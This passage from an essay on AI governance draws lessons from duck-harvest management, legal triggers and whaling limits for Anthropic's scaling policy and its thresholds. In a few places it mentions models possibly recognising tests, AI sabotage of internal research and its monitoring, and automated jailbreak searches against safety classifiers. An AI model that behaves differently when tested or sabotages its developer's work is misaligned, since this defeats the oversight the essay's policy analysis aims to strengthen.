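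This calculation assumes steady progress and accurate test results. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* lists among its limitations that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. The attackers in a test may also be less skilled than real ones. When Anthropic set its red-teaming goal, it acknowledged that it might one day face people more sophisticated than its bounty hunters.

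The reply to the objection therefore works only for some questions. Developers can learn from experience that a classifier misses things it should catch or that a test is too easy, but they cannot learn this way that crossing the dangerous level would be safe, because the only direct test is to cross it. Williams and colleagues rightly ask managers to consider the risk of doing nothing too, since an endangered species may die out while they hesitate. A developer that holds a model back loses income, and society may wait longer for the benefits, but the developer can still release the model later.

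### What to fix and what to leave open

This suggests that a developer should leave a part of a commitment open to revision if a mistake in it would show up before the next decision and the developer could then correct it. The developer should keep a part fixed if a mistake in it could cause irreversible harm. The developer may still amend a fixed part after finding a better way to prevent that harm, but a lack of problems so far is not a reason to amend it. Nor may the developer amend it while a pending decision about a model depends on it.

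Classifier settings should be open to revision, because a developer can see within days or weeks that a classifier is blocking ordinary biology students or letting through a new jailbreak, and can adjust it. The choice of tests should be open too. Anthropic's quick biology tests became much less useful once its models passed most of them, and a policy that required the company to rely on them would have offered little protection. But a developer should not replace a test while deciding how to respond to a model that has just triggered it.

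One rule to keep fixed is that no model past a capability threshold goes into use until its safeguards work, because releasing the model first and repairing it later would test the safeguards on the public. Another is that security strong enough to protect a model's weights must be in place before the model exists, because a theft can't be undone.

The security rule could be very restrictive. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which judged that security able to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. If the theft of a model by such hackers would be catastrophic, a fixed rule would mean not building that model yet.

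## Stating in advance how evidence will change the decision

A developer that leaves part of its commitment open to revision should decide beforehand what each possible result would mean. If it waits until it has the result, its staff can usually interpret it to support what they already wanted to do. The best-known programme that settles such questions in advance has set duck hunting seasons in the United States since 1995.

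Biologists had long argued about whether hunting reduces duck numbers. Many of the ducks that hunters kill might have died over the winter anyway, in which case a longer season would hardly affect how many return in spring. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a method called adaptive harvest management, which let it set seasons while the argument continued.

### How the duck programme works

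The programme has focused on mallards, which make up a large part of the American duck harvest. Mallards that breed in the middle of the continent determine the season for the states along the Mississippi and on the Great Plains.

The Service needs an objective before it can compare seasons. For these mallards, it wants the largest total harvest over the long run, which requires a healthy population. Until recently, it also valued a harvest less if it was likely to leave fewer than 8.5 million birds.

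It then chooses only between having no season and three packages called restrictive, moderate and liberal. Along the Mississippi, these allow 30, 45 and 60 days of hunting, with a daily limit of three ducks under the restrictive package and six under the others. The packages have barely changed since 1997, so nobody has to renegotiate every date and limit each year.

For most of the programme's history, the Service predicted mallard numbers with four models, made by combining two answers to each of two questions. One question was whether hunting deaths add to natural deaths or replace them. The other was how sharply breeding success falls as the population grows. With $P$ for ponds on the Canadian prairies and $N$ for breeding mallards, both in millions, the Service used two equations for $R$, the number of young females per adult female in autumn:

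$$R = 0.7166 + 0.1083P - 0.0373N$$

$$R = 1.1390 + 0.1376P - 0.1131N$$

With 3.5 million ponds and 8 million mallards, the equations give similar answers, 0.80 and 0.72. With 11 million mallards they give 0.69 and 0.38, so a year with a very large population can show which equation is more accurate.

Survey crews estimate the numbers of mallards and ponds every spring. Managers assign each model a probability, called its weight, and all four models started with equal weights in 1995. A computer program finds the package with the best expected long-run result for each combination of mallards, ponds and weights. Once the Service has chosen a package, it works out how many mallards each model predicts for the following spring. When the survey result arrives, the Service uses Bayes's rule to shift weight towards the models that predicted it better, and it uses the new weights in the next decision.

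This produces a table that anyone can use to check the decision. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) includes the table for the 2025 season. With 5 million ponds, 4 million mallards would have meant no season, 4.5 million a restrictive one, 5 million a moderate one, and 5.25 million or more a liberal one. The 2024 survey found 6.6 million mallards and 5.2 million ponds, so the table prescribed a liberal season.

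The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service used to write new federal regulations every year to put its harvest decisions into effect. In *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026), it announced that memoranda would replace them. The Service plans to issue a memorandum every three years, or sooner if something changes, and will still decide harvest levels annually.

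### A worked example

Suppose there are only two models and two packages. All the numbers in this example are invented. Model A assumes that hunting deaths add to natural ones, and predicts 7.0 million mallards next spring. Model B assumes that hunting deaths mostly replace natural ones, and predicts 8.0 million. Each model starts with a weight of 0.5. The survey then finds 7.9 million mallards, with a standard error of 0.5 million.

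If the errors follow a normal distribution, the likelihood of that result under each model is proportional to:

$$L_A = e^{-(7.9-7.0)^2/(2 \times 0.5^2)} = 0.198$$

$$L_B = e^{-(7.9-8.0)^2/(2 \times 0.5^2)} = 0.980$$

Bayes's rule multiplies each starting weight by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Model B's new weight is $0.980/(0.198+0.980)$, or about 0.83, which leaves 0.17 for Model A.

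Suppose the managers and hunters had also agreed on a score for each package under each model, based on the long-run harvest. A package's expected score is the weighted average of its scores under the two models.

| Package | Score if A is right | Score if B is right | Expected score before the survey | Expected score after the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 70 | 72 | 71.0 | 71.7 |
| Liberal | 55 | 80 | 67.5 | 75.8 |

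The survey result changes the better choice from the moderate season to the liberal one, and nobody has to reopen the objective, the packages or the models to make the change. If the survey had found 7.1 million mallards, the weights would have been reversed and the season would have stayed moderate.

Real managers learn more slowly than in this example, because its standard error covers only errors in the count, and models also make errors because of what they leave out. The Service estimated its models' prediction errors at about 17 percent. With errors that large, the same survey would move the weights only to 0.44 and 0.56, and the season would stay moderate. By the formula in Walters's salmon example, managers starting at even odds could expect to need more than nine years of such surveys to reach odds of twenty to one.

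### What changed after 1995

By 2006, the two models in which crowding has only a weak effect on breeding had a combined weight of 91 percent, and the two in which hunting deaths add to natural deaths had 58 percent (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, 2006). By 2019, those weights had risen to more than 99 percent and 72 percent, so after 24 years the Service had a clear answer about crowding but still only a tentative one about hunting.

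A likely reason is that the mallard population varied widely, between about 6 and 12 million, while the hunting rules did not. The Service has chosen the liberal package every year since 1998, so it could not observe what happens under the others. In *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, Johnson and Kendall (2002) classed the programme as passive adaptive management, which they expected to work nearly as well as deliberate experimentation, given the models and packages available.

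*Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests* (Johnson, 2011) found that by 2007 the evidence had changed the weights and made the harvest policy more conservative than in the early years. But mallards remained plentiful enough that the liberal package was still the best option.

Recorded predictions also helped the Service judge the effect of a single rule change. In 2002 it allowed seasons to open about a week earlier and close about a week later. It had predicted that this would raise the proportion of mallards that hunters shot by about 15 percent, but after two decades of data it put the increase at about 4 percent. The Service still warns that only a controlled experiment could reliably measure the effect.

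Sometimes all four models were wrong. Between 1998 and 1999, for example, the population grew from 9.9 million to 11.1 million, more than any of them had predicted, and the Service suspected that they all lacked some important factor. It revised the models extensively in 2002. In 2022 it replaced them with a single model that re-estimates each year how much hunting reduces survival and how much crowding reduces breeding. The new model allows for intermediate answers, such as hunting deaths being partly offset by fewer natural deaths.

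At about the same time, the Service dropped the goal of 8.5 million mallards from its objective. It expects the current strategy to keep the population at an average of 7.8 million. Patterson helps run a duck hunters' forum. In a discussion there, *Change To Federal Mallard Pop Goal and Impact on Seasons*, he noticed a large shift in the thresholds for each season and assumed that the missing goal explained it. He defends the Service's scientists against other hunters, but he thought that making the change while mallards were declining had given people who distrusted the scientists an argument against them.

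The new model and the new objective arrived so close together that outsiders could not easily tell how much of the shift came from evidence about ducks and how much from a change in what the Service wanted. Williams and colleagues call a change based on evidence technical learning and a change in objectives institutional learning. Managers on the Atlantic coast, who have their own rules, schedule a review for institutional learning every five years. An AI developer could likewise change its tests and its definition of unacceptable harm in separate revisions, which would make it easier to check each change for drift.

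### Predictions for a capability threshold

The equivalent uncertainty for an AI developer is how a test score relates to real harm. When Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, for example, they might have been able to give a novice dangerous help, or the tests might have measured only book knowledge rather than laboratory skill. A laboratory trial can help decide between these claims, provided their proponents write down what results they expect before it starts.

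Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 50 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task with a model's help. People who think the model is dangerous predict that 40 percent will finish. People who think bench skills are the obstacle predict 20 percent, about the same as without a model. The developer gives each claim a weight of 0.5. If 17 novices finish, the result is

$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.2}\right)^{17} \times \left(\frac{0.6}{0.8}\right)^{33} \approx 10$$

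times as likely under the first claim as under the second, and the weight on the first claim rises to 0.91.

The developer would also need a table like the duck managers', showing which safeguards apply at which weights. If wrongly leaving the safeguards off would be a hundred times as bad as applying them unnecessarily, the developer should apply them whenever the weight on the dangerous claim is above about 1 percent. In this trial, the weight would fall below that only if nine or fewer of the 50 novices finished. Even if bench skills were the obstacle, that would happen slightly less than half the time. A developer that did this calculation before the trial would know that the trial was too small to rely on for permission to relax its safeguards, and could enlarge it or cancel it.

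Hong and colleagues stated the success rates they expected when they planned their trial. Both figures were far too high, much as all four mallard models failed to predict the increase in 1999. A developer should therefore also say in advance what result would show that all of its claims are wrong.

Current AI policies contain some of these parts. Anthropic's safety levels were meant to be a small set of options fixed in advance, like the hunting packages, but the company left the higher levels largely undefined. Its regular model tests correspond to the spring survey. Its goal for automated jailbreak searches was a checkable prediction about the company's own progress, not about what a test score means.

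The connection between scores and harm is much less developed. The words "significantly help" in Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons do not specify which test score or trial result would count as significant, or what result would show that a test had been misleading. Most of the policies METR compared have capability thresholds, and all provide for revision, but a policy can have both without explaining how a particular result would change the threshold.

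This matters most when a model triggers a test and the developer has to decide whether the test was too cautious. If the people who doubt the test record beforehand what they expect a more realistic trial to show, their colleagues can check whether they were right. Without a record, the doubters can argue that the test was too cautious whatever the trial shows.

A developer could still abuse the method by choosing biased starting weights. If it gives the dangerous claim a weight of 1 percent, it has almost decided the matter before the trial begins. The duck managers avoided this by giving all their models equal starting weights. If a developer published its weights and predictions, critics could redo the calculation with their own weights, though the developer could still choose unfairly.

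### Whether ducks are too easy

Duck managers seem to have an easier job than AI developers because they get new data every year, the stakes are low, and they have an agreed goal.

However, the pandemic stopped the main mallard survey in 2020 and 2021, so the Service could not update its weights and had to set seasons using predicted populations. The standard error of its estimate for mid-continent mallards rose from 0.29 million in 2019 to 1.42 million in 2020.

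The Harvest Management Working Group's *2021 Annual Meeting Report* (2021) says that, with the prairies in drought, many biologists in the Mississippi states doubted the predictions and were uncomfortable with a liberal season for 2022–23. The Service could change a season it had already set only in "extreme situations", which nobody had defined. An AI developer would need to decide in advance what to do if a trial fails or its results are late.

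A more important difference is that duck managers can count what they care about. An AI developer can test whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, but the result will not show how many of the people who want to build a weapon would succeed with the model's help. Recorded predictions can improve the developer's knowledge of one step towards harm, but it will still have to use judgement about the rest.

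The stakes are low because if the Service allows too much hunting for a few years, it can shorten the season and let the population recover. This let it keep the longest season for decades while it learned. A developer facing irreversible harm should start with the strictest option and relax it only as evidence comes in.

Waterfowl managers have agreed less about the goal than they appear to. Johnson and Williams (1999), in *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, wrote that managers still could not agree on how to value harvests or share them out, and considered such disputes the greatest threat to the programme. Sixteen years later, Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, still thought managers needed to pay more attention to how society values waterfowl. In 2021 the Mississippi states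 drafted a list of ten objectives, on which avoiding closed seasons ranked above reducing uncertainty. The programme kept working because its written objective was precise enough to score the options, even though people went on arguing about it, and AI developers could write an objective that precise too.

The mallard record provides little evidence about whether an agency will follow its rule when doing so is painful, because the rule has kept prescribing the season that hunters like best. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* expects another liberal season in 2027–28. Scaup, diving ducks with their own similar programme, are a slightly better test. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management Hunting Season Report 2024* shows that the rule called for the restrictive option for scaup that year, and the Service adopted it. But tighter limits on one kind of duck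 are a much smaller sacrifice for hunters than holding back a new model would be for an AI company.

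## Writing triggers that compel an action

The duck managers' table assigns a hunting season to every survey result. If the managers dislike the assigned season, they have to set it anyway or openly break their own rule. Many adaptive management plans have no such table. They commit an agency to monitoring but let it decide whether the results require action.

A trigger is an advance commitment to take a stated action if monitoring produces a stated result. Schultz and Nie (2012), in *Decision-Making Triggers, Adaptive Management, and Natural Resources Law and Planning*, examined how American agencies use triggers on public land. They found that some agencies had welcomed the flexibility of adaptive management more than the learning. In 2005, for example, the US Forest Service said it needed to respond to new science more quickly. It issued rules that made forest plans "strategic and aspirational"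 and dropped some of its firmest standards, including one for keeping wildlife populations viable. A court found the rules unlawful in 2007, and the Forest Service reissued nearly the same ones a year later.

Schultz and Nie compare triggers to traffic lights. A red light marks a legal limit that the agency may not cross. A yellow light warns of harm early enough for the agency to slow down or add protection. A green light allows more activity once conditions are good enough. For instance, Montana's wolf plan allowed hunting when the state had more than 20 breeding pairs. In what Schultz and Nie call phased development, an agency considers opening a new area only after the developer has restored the last one to working habitat.

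If an agency ignores a yellow light, the drilling or logging continues, but if it never checks for a green light, the new area stays closed.

### What the triggers required

The triggers that Schultz and Nie collected differ widely in how much action they require. Under a plan for timberland owned by the company Plum Creek, a 1°C rise in stream temperature with logging meant new or revised streamside protection. At the Pinedale gas field in Wyoming, a 15 percent fall in mule deer required the Bureau of Land Management to choose a response from a list that included buying out leases and improving habitat. For the Columbia River dams, a "significant decline" in salmon led to "rapid response actions", so officials first had to agree on what was significant.

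Schultz and Nie described six cases at length and concluded that they were mostly contingency planning. The agencies promised to respond to a decline, but seldom to find out what had caused it. Deer numbers might fall because of drilling, a hard winter or disease, and buying out leases would help only if drilling was the cause. A trigger can protect deer even if nobody knows why their numbers fell, but managers who want to learn the cause also need competing predictions like those used in the duck programme.

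The agencies' promises were also hard to enforce. *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management* (Nie and Schultz, 2011), an earlier version with eight cases, found that some triggers were detailed and legally binding, while others only set off a range of possible measures. Many promises appeared in documents that did not bind the agency, or in guidelines it could set aside. Nie and Schultz stressed that agencies could choose to make their monitoring and responses binding. They recommended setting timelines in advance and naming who would design, carry out, interpret and pay for the monitoring.

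People argued most about where to set triggers, and several groups wanted more cautious ones. Schultz and Nie warn that a legal limit, such as the smallest population likely to survive, makes a poor trigger on its own because the response starts too late. AI developers also need to set triggers below the dangerous level so that they have time to respond.

### A trigger that led to a meeting

The delta smelt is a small, protected fish that lives only in the estuary of the Sacramento and San Joaquin rivers in California. Two large water projects, one federal and one state, pump water out of the rivers' delta for farms and cities. Under the Endangered Species Act, the US Fish and Wildlife Service had to judge whether the projects would jeopardise the species. It concluded that they would not, relying partly on an adaptive process for limiting the harm.

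The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, challenged that conclusion in *NRDC v. Kempthorne*, which a federal court decided in 2007. The process had triggers, including the previous year's fish count and the estimated length of the spawning season. But when conditions reached a trigger, a working group would meet only if it thought a meeting necessary. If it met, it would decide whether to recommend a change to a separate management team, which could adopt the recommendation or not.

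If each of these three steps happened 80 percent of the time when the smelt were in trouble, the projects would change their operations in only about half of those cases ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). Everyone involved would still have followed the plan in the other half.

The court ruled that this process was too uncertain and unenforceable to support the Service's conclusion. Drawing on an earlier case, it said that protective measures must be reasonably specific, certain to occur and possible to carry out. They must also have deadlines or other enforceable obligations and address the threat to the species.

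A year later, the same judge accepted the triggered measures for salmon and other migratory fish affected by the same two projects. Part of the river system had to stay at or below 56°F. If the water got warmer, the agencies had to look for another way to comply, and they had to consult the wildlife regulators again before deciding on the year's water deliveries. These duties were legally binding because they were conditions of the document that allowed the projects to harm some protected fish. The managers could not ignore a warm river without holding up water deliveries, the projects' main business.

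### How courts treated adaptive plans

*Adaptive Management in the Courts* (Ruhl and Fischman, 2010) reviewed the American case law. According to Schultz and Nie, it analysed 31 federal decisions that dealt directly with the legality of adaptive management, and the agencies lost more than half. Judges often liked the theory but were disappointed by what agencies did with it. Ruhl and Fischman call the usual practice "a/m-lite", a diluted form of adaptive management closer to improvised contingency planning. These losses do not mean that most plans would fail in court, since people tend to sue over the ones they consider weakest.

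Agencies often lost in court because they wanted to keep their options open and so could not show that they would meet a legal standard. Schultz and Nie describe cases in which agencies made this mistake in different ways.

One approach was to promise a plan later. Fort Huachuca, an army base in Arizona, used water needed by protected species. A draft of the wildlife regulators' opinion specified how much water the base had to save. The Army objected that this was beyond its authority, and the final version gave it three years to work out measures with others in the region. In 2002 a court ruled that the Army still had to meet its legal duty in the meantime. The court called the possible measures "merely suggestions" because they had no targets or dates.

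Other plans set a target but required no action if the agency missed it. When the government took Yellowstone's grizzly bears off the list of protected species, it relied on a strategy for keeping more than 500 bears. The states did not have to respond if too many bears died, and a court reversed the delisting in 2009.

The National Park Service set thresholds for snowmobile noise and air pollution in Yellowstone without explaining what crossing them would mean. Monitoring showed that noise and pollution had exceeded them several times. The Park Service argued that the thresholds were only early warnings, but it lost in court in 2008 because it had never said what level of harm would be unacceptable. Schultz and Nie suggest setting separate, clearly labelled thresholds for warnings and absolute limits.

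An agency could also depart from its own timetable. In 2000 the government said it would need about five years of data before changing how the Northwest Forest Plan protected the red tree vole, a small rodent. The Bureau of Land Management downgraded the vole in 2002, after the first annual review, and ended its special protection the next year. An appeals court ruled that the bureau should have formally amended the plan and analysed the effects, even though the plan had anticipated such changes.

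Courts accepted uncertainty when an agency dealt with it properly. They upheld an experiment that put California spotted owls at some short-term risk, because the agency had clearly committed to monitoring and had modelled the likely effects. Ruhl and Fischman found that large plans did better than small ones, and Schultz and Nie attribute this to the wider choice of protective measures that large plans offer.

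A judge can reject an agency's vague plan because a statute sets a standard the plan has to meet. Most voluntary AI policies don't have to meet such a standard. California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but a framework with weak requirements is easy to follow. The people who write AI policies therefore have to include the firm duties that a court would require of an agency.

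### A clear trigger without a guaranteed action

Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River, traps the sand that used to rebuild beaches and sandbars in the Grand Canyon downstream. In 2012 the Interior Department adopted a protocol for controlled floods. Scientists measure how much sand has come in from the Paria River, a tributary just below the dam, and use a model to calculate how large a flood that sand could support. If there is enough sand, the dam's operators can release a flood that lifts it from the riverbed onto the banks.

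The department held floods in 2012, 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2018. In 2015 there was enough sand, but officials decided against a flood because they feared it would spread green sunfish, an invasive predator, down the river. In 2021 there was again enough sand, but drought had left the reservoir behind the dam very low.

Both reasons were serious, and the protocol allowed officials to weigh other effects before releasing any water. So the sand trigger was precise, but meeting it only led officials to decide whether to start a flood. Holding back also meant losing new sand, because the river's ordinary flow gradually carries it away.

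A stricter protocol could have listed the acceptable reasons in advance, such as a reservoir below a stated level. If officials had a reason that nobody had foreseen, the protocol could have required them to publish an explanation and set a date to decide again.

### A checklist for writing a trigger

These cases suggest six things to write down for each trigger.

1. The measure. Someone has to be able to take it in time, and the rule should say how. Fish counts and water temperatures qualify.
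2. The value that sets off the action. "56°F" leaves little to argue about, while "significant decline" means that people have to settle the argument after the bad news arrives.
3. The deadline, counted from an event that the responsible people cannot put off. The Army's three years ran while its base went on using water.
4. The action, including any exceptions. A meeting is an action only if it has to end in a decision from a stated list.
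5. The default, meaning what happens if nobody acts. It should be the safer option, as when a new drilling area stays closed until someone shows that the old one has recovered.
6. The person responsible. Where several groups each have a part, as they did for the smelt, one person should answer for the result.

The default action matters most in a trigger because it applies when people fail to carry out the other parts. An agency that misses a deadline usually carries on as before, which is often what it wanted to do. If the default is to stop, the people who want to continue have a reason to do the monitoring.

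A harsh default also gives staff a stronger reason to choose an easy test or interpret an unclear result generously. Choosing the measure and its trigger value in advance gives them less opportunity to do so, though a developer may have good reasons to change its tests.

### One AI rule, before and after

Anthropic's 2023 policy set when the company had to retest its models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) handles this through Risk Reports and extra analyses of individual models between reports.

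| Checklist | 2023 rule | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Time and effective compute since the last tests | Time since the last Risk Report; how capable or risky a new model is |
| Value | Three months, or four times the compute | Three to six months, or "significantly" more capable or risky than models already analysed |
| Deadline | The end of each three-month interval | Six months for a Risk Report; for a riskier internal model, 30 days after Anthropic determines that it is one |
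| Action | Test for the next safety level's abilities | Publish an analysis of the risks |
| Default | None applied when a round of tests ran late | None stated |
| Person responsible | Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve Risk Reports |

The 2023 rule has the stronger trigger value because anyone with the company's figures could check whether compute had grown fourfold. Under version 3.4, Anthropic decides whether a model is significantly riskier. The 30 days to publish start only after it decides, and the policy sets no deadline for that decision, so the company could take two months to decide and still publish on time.

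Version 3.4 requires a stronger action, because readers can examine the reasoning in a published analysis. It also explicitly covers models that Anthropic uses only internally. At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report without redactions, and about once a year an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. These requirements make a missed deadline more likely to be discovered, but Anthropic doesn't have to stop anything if it misses one.

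Neither version has an effective default. In a review of its policy's first year, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest round of tests three days late, and gave this as one reason for moving to six-month intervals. Although three days hardly matter and longer intervals may well allow better tests, the company responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it, and the policy had nothing stronger to prevent a longer delay.

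The same review shows that precise numbers do not guarantee good tests. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. In one area, Anthropic did not design its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy required, because it could not confidently predict such a margin with its methods.

A better rule could combine the old numbers with the new reports. It could require the Responsible Scaling Officer to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of a model passing four times the effective compute of the last model analysed. Until the analysis came out, only the people testing the model could use the model. If compute turned out to be a poor guide to danger, the company could switch the trigger to a fixed score on a set of tasks, provided it did so before it had results for the model in question.

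### Public goals as an alternative

Since version 3.0, Anthropic's policy has required the company to maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as intended). The policy says the company will openly grade itself on these goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic may change the goals, although it says it will try not to make one less ambitious simply because it cannot meet it.

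Readers can use Anthropic's archive, *Previous goals*, to check how this has gone. The table covers the goals the company had completed or retired by 19 October 2026. Claude's constitution is Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave.

| Goal | First target date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Analyse the cost of running key systems under extreme security | 15 May 2026 | Date moved to 30 September; "broadly achieved" |
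| Build a prototype for verifying which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built |
| Report on how customer data retention affects safety | 1 April 2026 | Finished 29 March; no follow-up goal |
| Publish policy proposals for managing AI risk | 1 July 2026 | Complete by 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly done; retired 19 October |
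| Match or beat bug bounty hunters at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Completed 6 October 2026 |

Anthropic met most of these goals on or near the target date. The jailbreak goal had the clearest test of success. The company tested its automated system on eight questions from its bug bounties on three generations of biological weapons classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

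The changes to other goals are more mixed. Ten days before the extreme security analysis was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so the staff could work on more immediate security improvements. It explained why it expected these improvements to do more good, and it later built more of a prototype than the first phase had called for. But it left out the physical security controls the project had included.

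Anthropic's decision to retire its constitution goal mixed learning with postponement. The company had promised to check a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution. It ran the check, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. It had evidence for stopping, although it had designed the check to find only serious conflicts that Claude itself could detect. Anthropic also admitted that it had challenged its own arguments about alignment less thoroughly than planned, and gave no reason. It retired the goal 18 days after the target date and promised to say more about alignment goals later. It kept its promise to update the public constitution promptly, but the Roadmap no longer has a dated goal for alignment research or testing.

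### Whether goals work better than rigid rules

Anthropic argues that a public goal acts as a "forcing function" inside a company. Improving security takes work from many departments and sometimes conflicts with commercial priorities, and a public goal gives staff a reason to make time for it. The company also argues that it cannot yet know which safeguards future models will need, and it found that listing them was "overly rigid". It now prefers to specify what a developer would have to show about the remaining risk and leave the methods open.

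Experience supports part of this. Anthropic's best tests changed so often that it became impractical for the board to approve them in advance. A fixed list of safeguards might likewise have tied staff to measures that no longer suited the threat. Ambitious goals can also be useful when nobody knows whether a project will succeed. Under a rule that halted all releases if the automated jailbreak search failed, for example, Anthropic would probably have promised something easier.

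The main success that Anthropic cites for its forcing function is the ASL-3 safeguards, which it built under a firmer promise not to train or release models without adequate protection. The staff who built them knew that a model might be delayed until the safeguards were ready. That success is therefore weak evidence of how hard people will work towards a goal when the company can release a model without meeting it.

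In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that almost nothing in the policy constrains decisions to release a model, because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. He finds some good details in the Roadmap but nothing that seems likely to bind the company in an important way.

The Roadmap's goals usually include the deadline and action on the checklist, and some include a measurable result, but they lack a default. Anthropic has to report a missed goal, which may embarrass it, but it doesn't have to stop anything.

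Calendar dates also fit poorly with capabilities that may arrive early. One of Anthropic's open goals, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep complete records of all critical AI development inside the company and have AI search them for signs of sabotage or theft. Anthropic's policy lists these records among its planned protections for the automated R&D threshold, the point at which AI replaces the company's researchers or doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a filing of 10 November 2026, seven weeks before the goal was due, Anthropic said it had determined that it had met this threshold.

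Anthropic can still hold back when no rule requires it, as it did when it delayed its latest frontier model in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the company's recent steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. A trigger would matter more when the company's leaders did not want to pause.

Anthropic could turn some of its goals into triggers without giving up the rest. The deadline for the internal records could be their due date or the day a model reaches the automated R&D threshold, whichever comes first. Anthropic could promise that if the records are incomplete by then, no model may carry out large-scale research on its own until they are finished. Engineers could still choose how to build the record-keeping system, and people who wanted to use the models for research would have a strong reason to help finish it.

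## Measuring against a threshold when the evidence is unclear

Even when a trigger has a precise value, people may be unable to tell whether a model has reached it. The developer can then strengthen its safeguards only once someone shows that the model has crossed the threshold, or strengthen them unless someone shows that it hasn't. If the policy doesn't specify which rule applies, the people interpreting the results will decide.

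Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could not rule out either that models were useless to novices or that they helped considerably. After such a result, a developer would carry on as before if it waits for proof of danger, but would add safeguards if it wants proof of safety.

The burden of proof also affects how hard people look for an answer. If a developer may carry on until someone proves danger, a small, inconclusive trial suits it. A developer that has to show its model is safe has a reason to pay for a bigger trial, because an inconclusive result leaves it with expensive safeguards.

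### A whaling limit that falls when surveys stop

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), which governments set up in 1946, allowed large catches for decades while scientists argued about how many whales there were. In 1982 it voted to suspend commercial whaling, and its Scientific Committee began looking for a better way to set catch limits. This work led to the Revised Management Procedure, built around a formula by the scientist Justin Cooke.

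The procedure needs only a record of past catches and survey estimates of how many whales there are now, with their margins of error. Let $P$ be the number of whales, $D$ that number as a fraction of the population before whaling, and $\mu$ a measure of how fast the population can grow. The annual catch limit is

$$L = 3\mu(D - 0.54)P$$

if $D$ is above 0.54, and zero otherwise. With 50,000 whales and $\mu = 0.02$, a population at 80 percent of its original size would allow a catch of 780. At 60 percent the limit would be 180, and at 54 percent or less there would be no whaling.

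Nobody knows $D$ or $\mu$ exactly, so the managers calculate the catch limit across the whole range of possible values, giving more weight to values that fit the surveys. They then set the limit slightly below the median of the weighted results. Before any survey, they treat every value of $D$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. That puts 54 percent of the probability on values that allow no whaling, so the limit is zero until survey evidence shifts enough of the probability to values that allow it.

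They also have to keep the evidence current. After eight years without a new survey estimate, the limit falls each year by 20 percent of its original value. A limit of 500 whales would drop to 400, then 300, and reach zero in the fifth year. American duck managers had no such rule when the pandemic stopped their main survey, so they kept setting hunting seasons from predicted populations.

The committee tested Cooke's procedure and four rivals on simulated whale populations, each managed for a hundred years. It gave each procedure only the data that real managers would have. In some simulations, surveys counted too many whales or catch records were incomplete, and in others, disease killed much of the population. Because the committee knew the true number of whales, it could see how often each procedure let a population fall too low. An AI developer could test a threshold similarly, by simulating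 different speeds of progress and unreliable test scores and counting how often its safeguards came too late.

The IWC accepted the procedure in 1994 but has never used it to govern commercial whaling. Its members could not agree on inspection and observers, and many opposed whaling altogether. Norway, which objected to the suspension, sets its own limits with a version it adjusted to allow larger catches. The simulations are good evidence that the formula protects whales if people follow it, but they cannot show whether whaling countries would have accepted a falling limit after missing a survey.

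### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic followed a similar principle in May 2025. It applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not show that the model was safely below the threshold for biological weapons. On the same day, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, without those safeguards because it could still rule out the danger for that model.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity". Its models had clearly come close to some thresholds, including the one for biological weapons, but its tests could not establish whether they had crossed them.

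Anthropic said it had dealt with unclear evidence by taking precautions, but it also saw a drawback. A company that says it cannot rule out a danger gives governments and competitors a weak reason to act. This is a fair point about persuasion, but not much of an argument for delaying safeguards, since the evidence would be just as ambiguous without them.

A more serious difficulty is that ruling out a danger becomes harder with each new model. A company that applies safeguards whenever it can't prove a model is safe will end up applying them well below its written threshold. This was tolerable for biological risks because the classifiers blocked only a narrow class of requests, so a false alarm did limited harm to the business. It is harder to accept for automated AI research, where the safeguards may include slowing down the research.

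### How Anthropic defined automated R&D

AI that speeds up AI research could bring every other dangerous ability before anyone has safeguards for it. Anthropic's policy of March 2025 had two thresholds for this. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The higher one, AI R&D-5, was the ability to fit two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year in that period, so two years' progress in one would mean growth of roughly 1,000-fold. Crossing the higher threshold would have required at least ASL-4 security.

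Anthropic soon found it hard to rule out that its newest models had crossed the lower threshold. It again took a precaution and began publishing reports on whether these models might sabotage its work, without first settling the question of whether they had crossed it.

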